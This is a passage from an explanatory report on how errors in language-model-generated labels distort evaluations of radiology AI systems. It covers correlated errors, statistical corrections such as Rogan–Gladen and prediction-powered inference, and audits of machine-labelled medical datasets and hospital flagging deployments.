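The formulas fail if the labeller and the system tend to be wrong about the same patients. For example, a set of 10,000 scans might include 1,000 critical ones, and the labeller might recognise all 1,000 but mislabel 450 others as critical. The system under test catches 800 of the critical scans (a sensitivity of 80%) and raises 450 false alarms (a specificity of 95%). Its apparent performance depends on how many of those false alarms are for scans the labeller also got wrong.

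| System's false alarms on mislabelled scans | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 94.7% |
| 23 (independent errors) | 57% | 95.0% |
| 225 (half) | 71% | 97.4% |
| 450 (all) | 86% | 100% |

The first row shows the worst case and the last row the best. Independent errors give a result very close to the worst case because two sets of uncommon errors seldom overlap by chance. Random trials such as the Emory researchers' therefore mostly fall near the bottom of the possible range. The researchers acknowledge that their trials assume independence and may miss dependencies between a labeller and a system in real use.

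In the last row, a system that misses one critical scan in five appears to miss one in seven and to raise no false alarms. Apparent sensitivity exceeds true sensitivity here whenever the system flags mislabelled scans more often than real critical ones.

Shared misses have a similar effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% is compared with a reference test that detects only half of the patients with the disease. If the two tests' errors are independent, the apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease, it rises to 96%, because the reference test also misses most of the cases that the new test misses. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives the general rule that independent errors usually make a classifier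 look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better.

In radiology, a system can share errors with its test labels because of how researchers built it. For example, the King's College group's report labels missed many bleeds that radiologists had left out of their reports. On a test set labelled the same way, a system trained on accurate image labels would detect some of those bleeds and lose points for it, while a system trained on the report labels would tend to ignore them and be marked correct.

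Different language models also often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies.

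The team then used the more accurate models as judges of the others. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and underrated stronger models, because it marked correct answers as wrong when it would have missed them. These were general knowledge questions, so the size of the effect may differ for radiology reports. But the same bias puts a newer system at a disadvantage when it is tested against an older model's labels.

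Shared errors also limit how much a second model can help. Suppose another model with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% checks the 468 alerts in the earlier example, and the hospital keeps only those that both models support. If the errors are independent, 151 true alerts and 9 false ones remain, so precision rises from 37% to 94% while sensitivity falls to 76%. If the second model repeats 80% of the first model's false alarms, 235 false alerts remain and precision rises only to 39%, but the hospital still loses 23 true alerts.

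Evidence on judges suggests the second outcome is a real danger. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models from other vendors, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, even when set to reason at length. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The judges may have applied the grading rules too literally or lacked knowledge of conventions that the human raters took for granted, but the data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

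Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. Some statistical methods estimate each labeller's accuracy from how often labellers agree, without known correct answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these methods usually assume independent errors and fail when models share them. If every model gives the same wrong answer, no disagreement reveals the error.

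### Training on wrong labels

The effect of wrong labels in training data depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* traces random errors to causes such as a tired annotator's slips, and errors that depend on the class to unconscious bias or a misunderstood definition. A language model with a fixed prompt doesn't get tired, but it can make the second kind of error by misapplying the same definition thousands of times.

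Consider first a labeller that misses some critical scans and over-calls some others, but at the same rate whatever the scan looks like. If a scan has a true probability p of being critical, the probability that it carries a critical label is:

p′ = (1 − Sp_L) + (Se_L + Sp_L − 1)·p

An image-reading system trained on enough of these labels learns p′ instead of p. If the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%, the system gives a clearly normal scan a probability of 8% and a clearly critical one 90%. The order of the scans doesn't change, so AUC need not fall, but the cut points have to change. A hospital that alerted doctors to any scan above 5% would now send an alert for every scan. The system also needs more training data because the difference between the classes is smaller.

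Suppose the labeller calls every long-known pleural effusion critical and is otherwise perfect. A system trained on its labels learns the same mistake, and more data labelled the same way reinforces it. This is the more likely kind of error in significance labels, because so many of the models' mistakes come from how the categories are defined.

*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* measured how wrong labels in training and test data affect models that predict gestational diabetes from early pregnancy data. Compared with validated diagnoses, 18.5% of the positive diagnoses in the hospital records were wrong, and 14% of the true cases were missing. Correcting the training labels made a negligible difference to performance, but correcting the test labels raised average precision, a summary of precision across all cut points. Performance declined gradually as the researchers added more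 errors to the training labels.

The study used logistic regression, a simple method that, unlike neural networks that read images, can't memorise individual patients. According to *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, noisy labels may force such networks to memorise wrong answers instead of learning patterns that apply to new cases.

In the diabetes study, adding false positives to the test labels lowered the AUC but raised average precision, probably because average precision usually rises with the share of cases labelled positive. A team that tracked only average precision could therefore mistake errors in the test labels for an improvement in the model.

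A test set with the same systematic errors as the training set can hide the effects of those errors. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* trained models to find calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays after making the boxes around it consistently too small or too large. It concluded that testing on noisy data may disguise the effects of noisy training data. A researcher with a limited number of expert labels should therefore use them on the test set first.

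### Correcting a prevalence estimate

If researchers know how often a labeller is wrong, they can correct some results without correcting any individual label. The oldest method, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 for screening tests, estimates the true prevalence from the share of cases that an imperfect test calls positive. That share, p, contains true positives and false positives:

p = P·Se_L + (1 − P)(1 − Sp_L)

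Solving for P gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

P = (p + Sp_L − 1) / (Se_L + Sp_L − 1)

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92% labels 15% of a hospital's reports as critical. The true share of critical reports is then (0.15 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.07/0.82, or about 8.5%. Nearly half of the model's critical labels are wrong, and the correction doesn't show which ones.

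Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this method to language models that grade other models' answers. Their confidence interval also accounts for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers have to estimate from a human-labelled calibration set. If the model in the example labelled 10,000 reports and the calibration set had 100 critical and 100 non-critical reports, their formula would give an interval from about 1% to 14%, so the corrected figure of 8.5% is very imprecise.

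Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the model's specificity, because most reports are non-critical. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small pilot sample and then dividing the remaining expert labels unequally between non-critical and critical reports. With 180 non-critical and 20 critical reports, the interval narrows to about 3% to 14% for the same number of expert labels.

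The denominator, Se_L + Sp_L − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses at random. The estimate's variance grows with 1/J², so a weak labeller makes the correction unstable. In Kanzawa and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had a J of 0.445 when judging which chest X-ray patients needed further assessment, compared with 0.82 in the example. With that lower J and everything else in the example unchanged, the interval would be 1.8 times as wide.

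The labeller must also be equally accurate wherever researchers apply the correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having language models judge two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both scores with the calibration from one model could make the comparison confidently favour the wrong model. In some of Fiedler's simulations, this gave worse results than no correction.

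The same could happen if a team validated its labels on one hospital's reports and used the figures to compare two hospitals, or validated the judge on one report-writing system and then compared two systems. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each source and reporting the difference. The interval for that difference must include zero for the sources to share a calibration, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

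### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a random sample of the reports, and the researchers subtract the model's average error on that sample from its result on the rest:

estimate = model's positive share on all other reports − (model's positive share on the sample − experts' positive share on the sample)

Suppose the model labels 15% of 10,000 reports critical. In a separate random sample of 500, it labels 78 critical (15.6%) and the experts label 45 (9.0%). The model's share in the sample is 6.6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 reports is 15 − 6.6, or 8.4%.

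The experts' 45 reports alone would have given an estimate of 9.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas that show what the model adds. The table applies them to the example, with a true prevalence of 8.5%, a label sensitivity of 90% and a label specificity of 92%.

| Method | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
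| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 |
| Experts' 500 labels alone | ±2.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 |

The plain version is slightly less precise than ignoring the model's 10,000 labels, because the model makes nearly as many errors as there are critical reports. The tuned version gives the model's labels the weight that minimizes the margin of error, here about 0.48. It is as precise as about 820 expert labels alone, which is a useful gain but much smaller than 10,000 extra labels might suggest. Chen and colleagues also prove that the plain version always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

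Another reason Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen is that it can adjust for a change in the share of critical reports. Suppose the experts' sample comes from a hospital where 8.5% of reports are critical, and the team applies the correction at a second hospital where 2% are. If the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both, it labels 9.6% of the second hospital's reports critical. Rogan–Gladen recovers the true 2.0%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the first hospital's error of 6.5 points and gives 3.2%, which is too high because the model overcounts critical reports by more where there are fewer of them. But if the model's specificity drops to 90% at the second hospital, Rogan–Gladen gives 4.4%. With either method, the team still needs a random sample of expert labels from the place where it will use the result.

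### Correcting a system's sensitivity and specificity

Researchers can also invert the formulas for apparent sensitivity and specificity to calculate the true values from the apparent ones. In the opening example, using the labeller's specificity of 95% corrects an apparent sensitivity of 69% to the true value of 100%. But if the researchers had estimated that specificity as 96%, the corrected sensitivity would be 91%, and if they had estimated it as 94%, it would be 111%. A calibration set of 200 reports can easily produce an error of one percentage point in the estimated specificity.

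*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this correction in simulations. It worked well when the test and the reference standard made independent errors and the condition was neither very rare nor very common. Below 10% or above 90% prevalence, it could produce values under 0% or over 100%. At 1% prevalence, the average corrected sensitivity was about 5 trillion, because the denominator was almost zero in some samples. When the errors were correlated, the correction failed at any prevalence unless the correlation was close to zero.

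Rounding can hide impossible values. In Sherwin's second worked example, the corrected specificity appears as 1.00, but the formula gives 1.015. Specificity can't exceed 1, so the assumed accuracy of the reference standard can't fit those data exactly.

Published corrections can also shift estimates in the wrong direction. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared two correction methods on a study of cell samples that doctors use to find precancerous changes, with biopsy as the imperfect reference. The uncorrected sensitivity was 65%. One method raised it to 89%, while the other, attributed to Brenner, lowered it to 50%. Sherwin argues that Brenner's equations were not meant as a correction, since they calculate apparent values from true ones. They have the same form as the formulas above, so applying them to an apparent value distorts it a second time.

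### How few critical cases a validation contains

All these corrections depend on expert-labelled cases. At 2% prevalence, a random sample of 500 reports contains only about 10 critical ones. If a model catches 9 of the 10, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%.

Checking mainly the reports that the model flagged saves effort but measures precision, not sensitivity. In the example with 468 alerts, experts could review every alert and confirm 174, but 26 of the 9,532 unflagged reports are also critical. A random sample of 500 unflagged reports would contain one or two of these on average. If the experts found one, they would estimate 19 missed reports and a sensitivity of 90%. If they found three, they would estimate 57 missed reports and a sensitivity of 75%. If they found none, they would estimate a sensitivity of 100%, although a value as low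 as 75% would still be plausible.

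## Audits of machine-made labels already in use

Researchers often use machine-made labels long before anyone checks them. Later audits usually found errors concentrated in a few labels or one kind of evidence, which an overall accuracy figure had hidden. Most of these audits cover whether a finding is present or needs follow-up, so they are relevant to significance labels mainly for the kinds of error they found.

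### Relabelling a chest CT dataset

CT-RATE is a large public collection of chest CT scans and their reports, with labels extracted from the reports for 18 abnormalities. Developers use it to train and compare systems that interpret scans. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 of the reports in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*. They instructed the model to count uncertain findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent.

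The old and new labels agreed in 96.4% of 439,812 cases, with a kappa of 0.884. Roughly a third of the 15,800 or so disagreements concerned lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), for which kappa was only 0.31. Some of CT-RATE's positive labels came from reports that mentioned only small nodes, a few millimetres across. The label depends on how large a node must be to matter, so it needs a cut point, like a significance label.

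Radiologists then compared a sample of the disputed labels with the reports.

| Disputed labels | Reviewed | GPT-5.4 right | CT-RATE right | Both acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 other conditions | 100 | 72 | 25 | 3 |
| Lymphadenopathy | 100 | 91 | 8 | 1 |

The radiologists agreed with GPT-5.4 in 74% of disagreements about the other 17 conditions, excluding the three cases where both labels were acceptable. Adopting its label in every such disagreement would correct about three labels for each one it made wrong.

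Reviewing only disagreements can't reveal errors that both labellers made. If both were wrong on 1% of the 424,000 labels they agreed on, more than 4,200 errors would remain in the dataset. Such a review also makes the original labels look worse than they are, because it skips the many easy cases that both got right.

Yamagishi and colleagues also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 conditions. Against their labels, the average F1 score was 93.8% for the original labels and 95.1% for GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 did clearly better in disputed cases, but its overall advantage was 1.3 percentage points, which is too small for 100 reports to establish firmly. A condition present in 5% of reports would appear in only about five of the 100.

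Another 12 reports have no GPT-5.4 label because the cloud provider's content filter blocked them. Losing 12 of 24,446 reports hardly affects a dataset, but an alerting system would have to send blocked reports to a person, or it would treat them as if they contained nothing critical.

### Findings that the report leaves out

Yamagishi's radiologists worked from the text, so they couldn't check the labels against the scans. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) makes that check for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in MIMIC-CXR, whose labels come from older rule-based programs. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 chest X-ray studies and found an enlarged heart in 1,080. The programs had labelled only 14 of those 1,080 positive.

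In 55 of the 1,066 missed cases, the report explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart, and in the other 1,011 it didn't mention one. An audit that checked the programs' labels only against the report text would have counted them as correct in these cases.

The sample probably exaggerates the problem. Half of the studies showed an enlarged heart, and the programs had labelled 1,998 of the 2,160 "No Finding". The researchers stress that nearly half of the "No Finding" studies showed an enlarged heart, but in this sample that share could hardly have been much lower. An omission also means something different for a significance label, because a radiologist who left out a slightly enlarged heart may have judged that it didn't matter, and "not significant" would then match that judgement.

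### A ground truth that relied on symptoms

A loosely defined label caused problems in a study of patient privacy. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on family doctors' notes and tested whether it would reveal sensitive diagnoses such as HIV or depression. To establish the ground truth, GPT-5 read the patients' real notes and identified who had each diagnosis. GPT-5 also judged whether the notes generated by the trained model disclosed a diagnosis. The prompt for this second task told it to answer "positive" if a reader could reasonably guess the diagnosis, and to count symptoms as evidence.

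A person labelled 300 generated notes without seeing the judge's answers, and the two agreed on 85% of them (kappa 0.72). The judge missed no disclosed diagnosis, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. Fifteen of those errors were among the 18 verdicts based only on symptoms. For example, the judge might count poor sleep and worry as an anxiety disorder. Precision was 17% for the symptom-only verdicts and 88% for the rest.

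A human reviewer then checked every positive label that relied only on symptoms and changed 118 of 186 to negative in the ground truth (63%) and 890 of 1,084 in the generated notes (82%). The ground truth was meant to contain about 1,200 positive labels, so roughly one in ten was wrong for this reason alone.

The correction may have introduced new errors. The reviewer judged the passages that GPT-5 had cited, so a patient whose notes contained better evidence elsewhere could have lost a correct label. The review also looked for false positives, and the evidence on missed diagnoses is limited. Finding all 32 true positives in the blinded sample is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%.

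The team also found 29 patients labelled negative although GPT-5 had cited evidence of their diagnosis. Failed calls to the model had left duplicate records. On review, 24 of the 29 labels became positive. Testing GPT-5's accuracy on sample notes would not have exposed this fault, because it lay in the software around the model.

### A benchmark with many wrong answers

MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can use a patient's notes to calculate medical scores such as CURB-65, which helps doctors judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and a program combined them into the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the 1,047 test answers.

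They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each answer five times, with access to web search and to the record of how the benchmark had derived the answer. They counted an answer as a likely error if at least four of the checks found a problem with it, which flagged 279 answers, or 26.6%. In one, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program had counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient with low blood sugar.

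Gemini then recalculated the scores without seeing the old answers, again five times each. Its runs agreed closely enough to give a new label in 887 cases. In 286 of these, the new label either contradicted the old answer or marked the score as impossible to calculate from the notes. Those 286 cases are 27.3% of the full test set, close to the first result. But the same model produced both figures, so if it misapplied a scoring rule, both would be wrong in the same way.

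Physicians recalculated 50 cases without seeing the old or new label. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the old one in 10. These were among the most disputed cases, so the old labels' 20% agreement rate doesn't describe the whole benchmark. One physician handled each case, and by their answers the new labels were wrong in 13 cases.

The errors had a large effect on test scores. Four leading models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the old labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Some of this gain may come from the tested models making the same mistakes as Gemini, but much of it probably comes from the new labels being more accurate, because the physicians often rejected the old answers.

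Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on each set of labels. On the 50 physician-checked cases, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%. The gap was only about one point on related medical tests, so the wrong labels mainly taught the model wrong answers to this kind of question.

### Monitoring a brain haemorrhage detector

Hospitals that buy AI software need to know whether it keeps working, and they can check it cheaply against the radiologist's report on each scan. In *Practical Use of LLMs to Adjudicate Radiology Reports*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues tried this on a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain, using its results and the reports for 16,172 head CT scans. Five small language models read the impression section of each report and decided by majority vote whether it described a haemorrhage.

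Kappa between the majority vote and a manual review of 390 randomly chosen reports was 0.68, and rose to 0.75 when the team dropped the two weakest models. A new sample might show a smaller gain, because the team had used the same 390 reports to help identify the weakest model. The detector's F1 score was nearly the same with either version of the vote as the reference standard.

In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) later extended the work to 29,766 scans and nine models, including GPT-4o. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the report impressions and found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, often because an impression such as "no change" can't be understood without an earlier report. The team excluded these from the analysis, but a monitoring system in daily use would have to label them.

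The best single model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72% on the rest. These figures probably understate its accuracy on ordinary reports, because the radiologists mainly reviewed cases where the detector and the models' vote disagreed. Flanders and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation that found only one missed haemorrhage and no ambiguous reports. Its 200 cases were an easier sample, drawn at random from scans that a detector had flagged, and its researchers had first developed their prompt on a set of reports.

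Some of the errors came from the prompt, which specified "intracranial" haemorrhage but gave no guidance on bleeding outside the skull. The models often mistook scalp swelling or bruising for a brain haemorrhage.

The choice of reference standard also changed the detector's score. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, the same detector outputs scored 0.52 against GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 against the vote of all nine models. Both scores may be too high, because the radiologists saw the detector's result before they wrote their reports.

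### Flags in hospitals

Several hospitals have published figures on systems that read reports and flag findings. The systems below look for findings that need follow-up over weeks or months, the area where the American College of Radiology's working group expected software to help most.

*Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings* (2026) covers five emergency departments where clinicians saw GPT-4o's flags during routine care. In *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations*, Morton describes a three-month test of Llama 3 70B at Parkland Health in Dallas that did not affect care. Two hospitals used other language-processing software. Medical Xpress (2022) and Radiology Business described Northwestern Medicine's system, and *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules*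 covers the other hospital's.

| Deployment | Reports read | Flagged | Flags per 1,000 reports | Clinicians' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five emergency departments | – | 4,972 visits in 81 days | – | Reviewed 1,864 of the flagged visits |
| Parkland | 120,000 | 9,600 | 80 | None, as nobody received the flags |
| Northwestern | 460,000 in a year | 23,000 | 50 | Nearly 5,000 interactions in 13 months |
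| Lung nodule centre | 76,507 | 389 nodules | 5 | 43 extra appointments, 3 procedures |

The emergency departments together received about 61 flagged visits a day, and clinicians never opened the flags for 62.5% of them. Of the 1,864 flags they reviewed, they marked 1,850 (99%) as accurate. This probably overstates the model's precision, since busy clinicians may have opened the flags they expected to be right. When clinicians recorded that they had told the patient, they copied the model's text word for word 84% of the time, so some may not have checked it closely. The researchers reviewed only flagged visits, so the number of missed findings is unknown.

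Parkland tested its model on 10,000 randomly selected reports. The model correctly flagged 513 that recommended follow-up, compared with 83 for the hospital's existing system, which relies on radiologists inserting a set phrase. The model was 98.7% accurate, which means it made about 130 errors. Even if all of them were false alarms, it flagged at most 6.4% of the reports. In the three-month run it flagged 8%. Either the mix of reports had changed or the model was raising more false alarms than in the test. Finding out which would require manually reviewing some of the run's 9,600 flags.

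The Parkland system ran silently, so it can't have led to more scheduled scans, although Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* credits it with them. The researchers say that further work must show whether the flags lead to completed imaging.

The lung nodule study comes closest to measuring a benefit to patients. Two weeks after the software flagged the 389 nodules, 117 patients' records (30%) contained no sign that anyone had noticed the nodule, and 67 of those nodules were larger than 8 mm. Follow-up led to the 43 extra appointments, or about one for every nine nodules flagged. A missing note doesn't prove that a doctor overlooked the nodule, but the appointments show that the flags changed some patients' care.

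Flag rates can also depend on who wrote the report. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 checked 638 reports for inconsistencies and flagged 90, rating 6 of them critical. It flagged 4.8% of one radiologist's reports and 27.5% of another's. The second radiologist may make more mistakes, or may write in a way that the model misreads. A hospital would need to review samples of both radiologists' reports before drawing any conclusion about its staff.

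### Practical checks and their limits

The most useful check is to have a person label a random sample without seeing the machine's answers, which could sway their judgement. In the privacy study, checking 300 notes quickly exposed a serious fault, partly because the judge had listed the evidence for each verdict and the team could see what the errors had in common. The labels in such a sample depend on the reader's own threshold, so two readers are better than one. The sample can also be far too small to test a rare class. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) tested their GPT-4o prompt on only 100 expert-labelled cases before using it on 52,719 head CT reports.

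Experts can instead read a larger share of the cases likely to belong to the rare class, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 reports as critical, and experts read 200 flagged and 300 unflagged reports. They find 120 critical reports among the flagged ones and 3 among the unflagged ones. Without weighting, the model's sensitivity appears to be 120/123, or 98%. Scaled up to all 10,000 reports, the results suggest that the model found about 300 critical reports and missed about 95, a sensitivity of 76%. This estimate is still uncertain because it depends on only three missed reports.

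Confidence scores can show where expert time is best spent. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026), in *RadAnnotate*, trained models to mark the anatomy and findings in chest X-ray reports and to pass reports below a confidence cut point to experts. Depending on the cut point, the models handled 55% to 90% of reports alone, and their output scored 0.86 to 0.92 for agreement with the experts', where 1 is perfect. They were weakest on uncertain findings, which a significance label often depends on. A model can also be confident and wrong, and those reports never reach an expert. The privacy study suggests also sending a person every verdict with a weak kind of evidence, however confident the model is.

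Asking several models costs little and often helps a little. A majority vote of GPT-5.4, its smaller version and DeepSeek V3.2 raised the average F1 score on CT-RATE from 95.1% to 96.0%. But models often make the same errors, and two of those three come from the same developer. A vote also cannot make up for a gap in the prompt, because every model works from the same instructions, as the scalp injuries in the haemorrhage study show.

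A language model judge needs a new test whenever the model, the prompt or the source of the texts changes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges that look for important facts missing from AI-written clinical notes, first on a constructed benchmark and then on real notes, applying the same rules for raising an alarm to both.

| Judge | Omissions detected: benchmark | Omissions detected: real notes | False alarms: benchmark | False alarms: real notes |
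|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 51.7% | 2.7% | 22.4% |
| Single refined prompt | 36.9% | 85.1% | 6.2% | 44.2% |

Both judges detected more omissions on the real notes and raised many more false alarms. Their ability to tell good notes from bad ones hadn't fallen, but each judge's rule for flagging notes had in effect become much looser. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since the real notes that counted as clean could contain omissions nobody had found.

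When a hospital changes its model or prompt, it can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of expert-labelled reports. It should measure overall accuracy and count how many individual labels change, then compare that count with how many change when the same version runs twice. The fixed set will slowly stop resembling current reports as scanners, patients and reporting habits change, so it needs a fresh random sample from time to time. The new reports also need expert labels, ideally from readers who haven't seen the model's labels.
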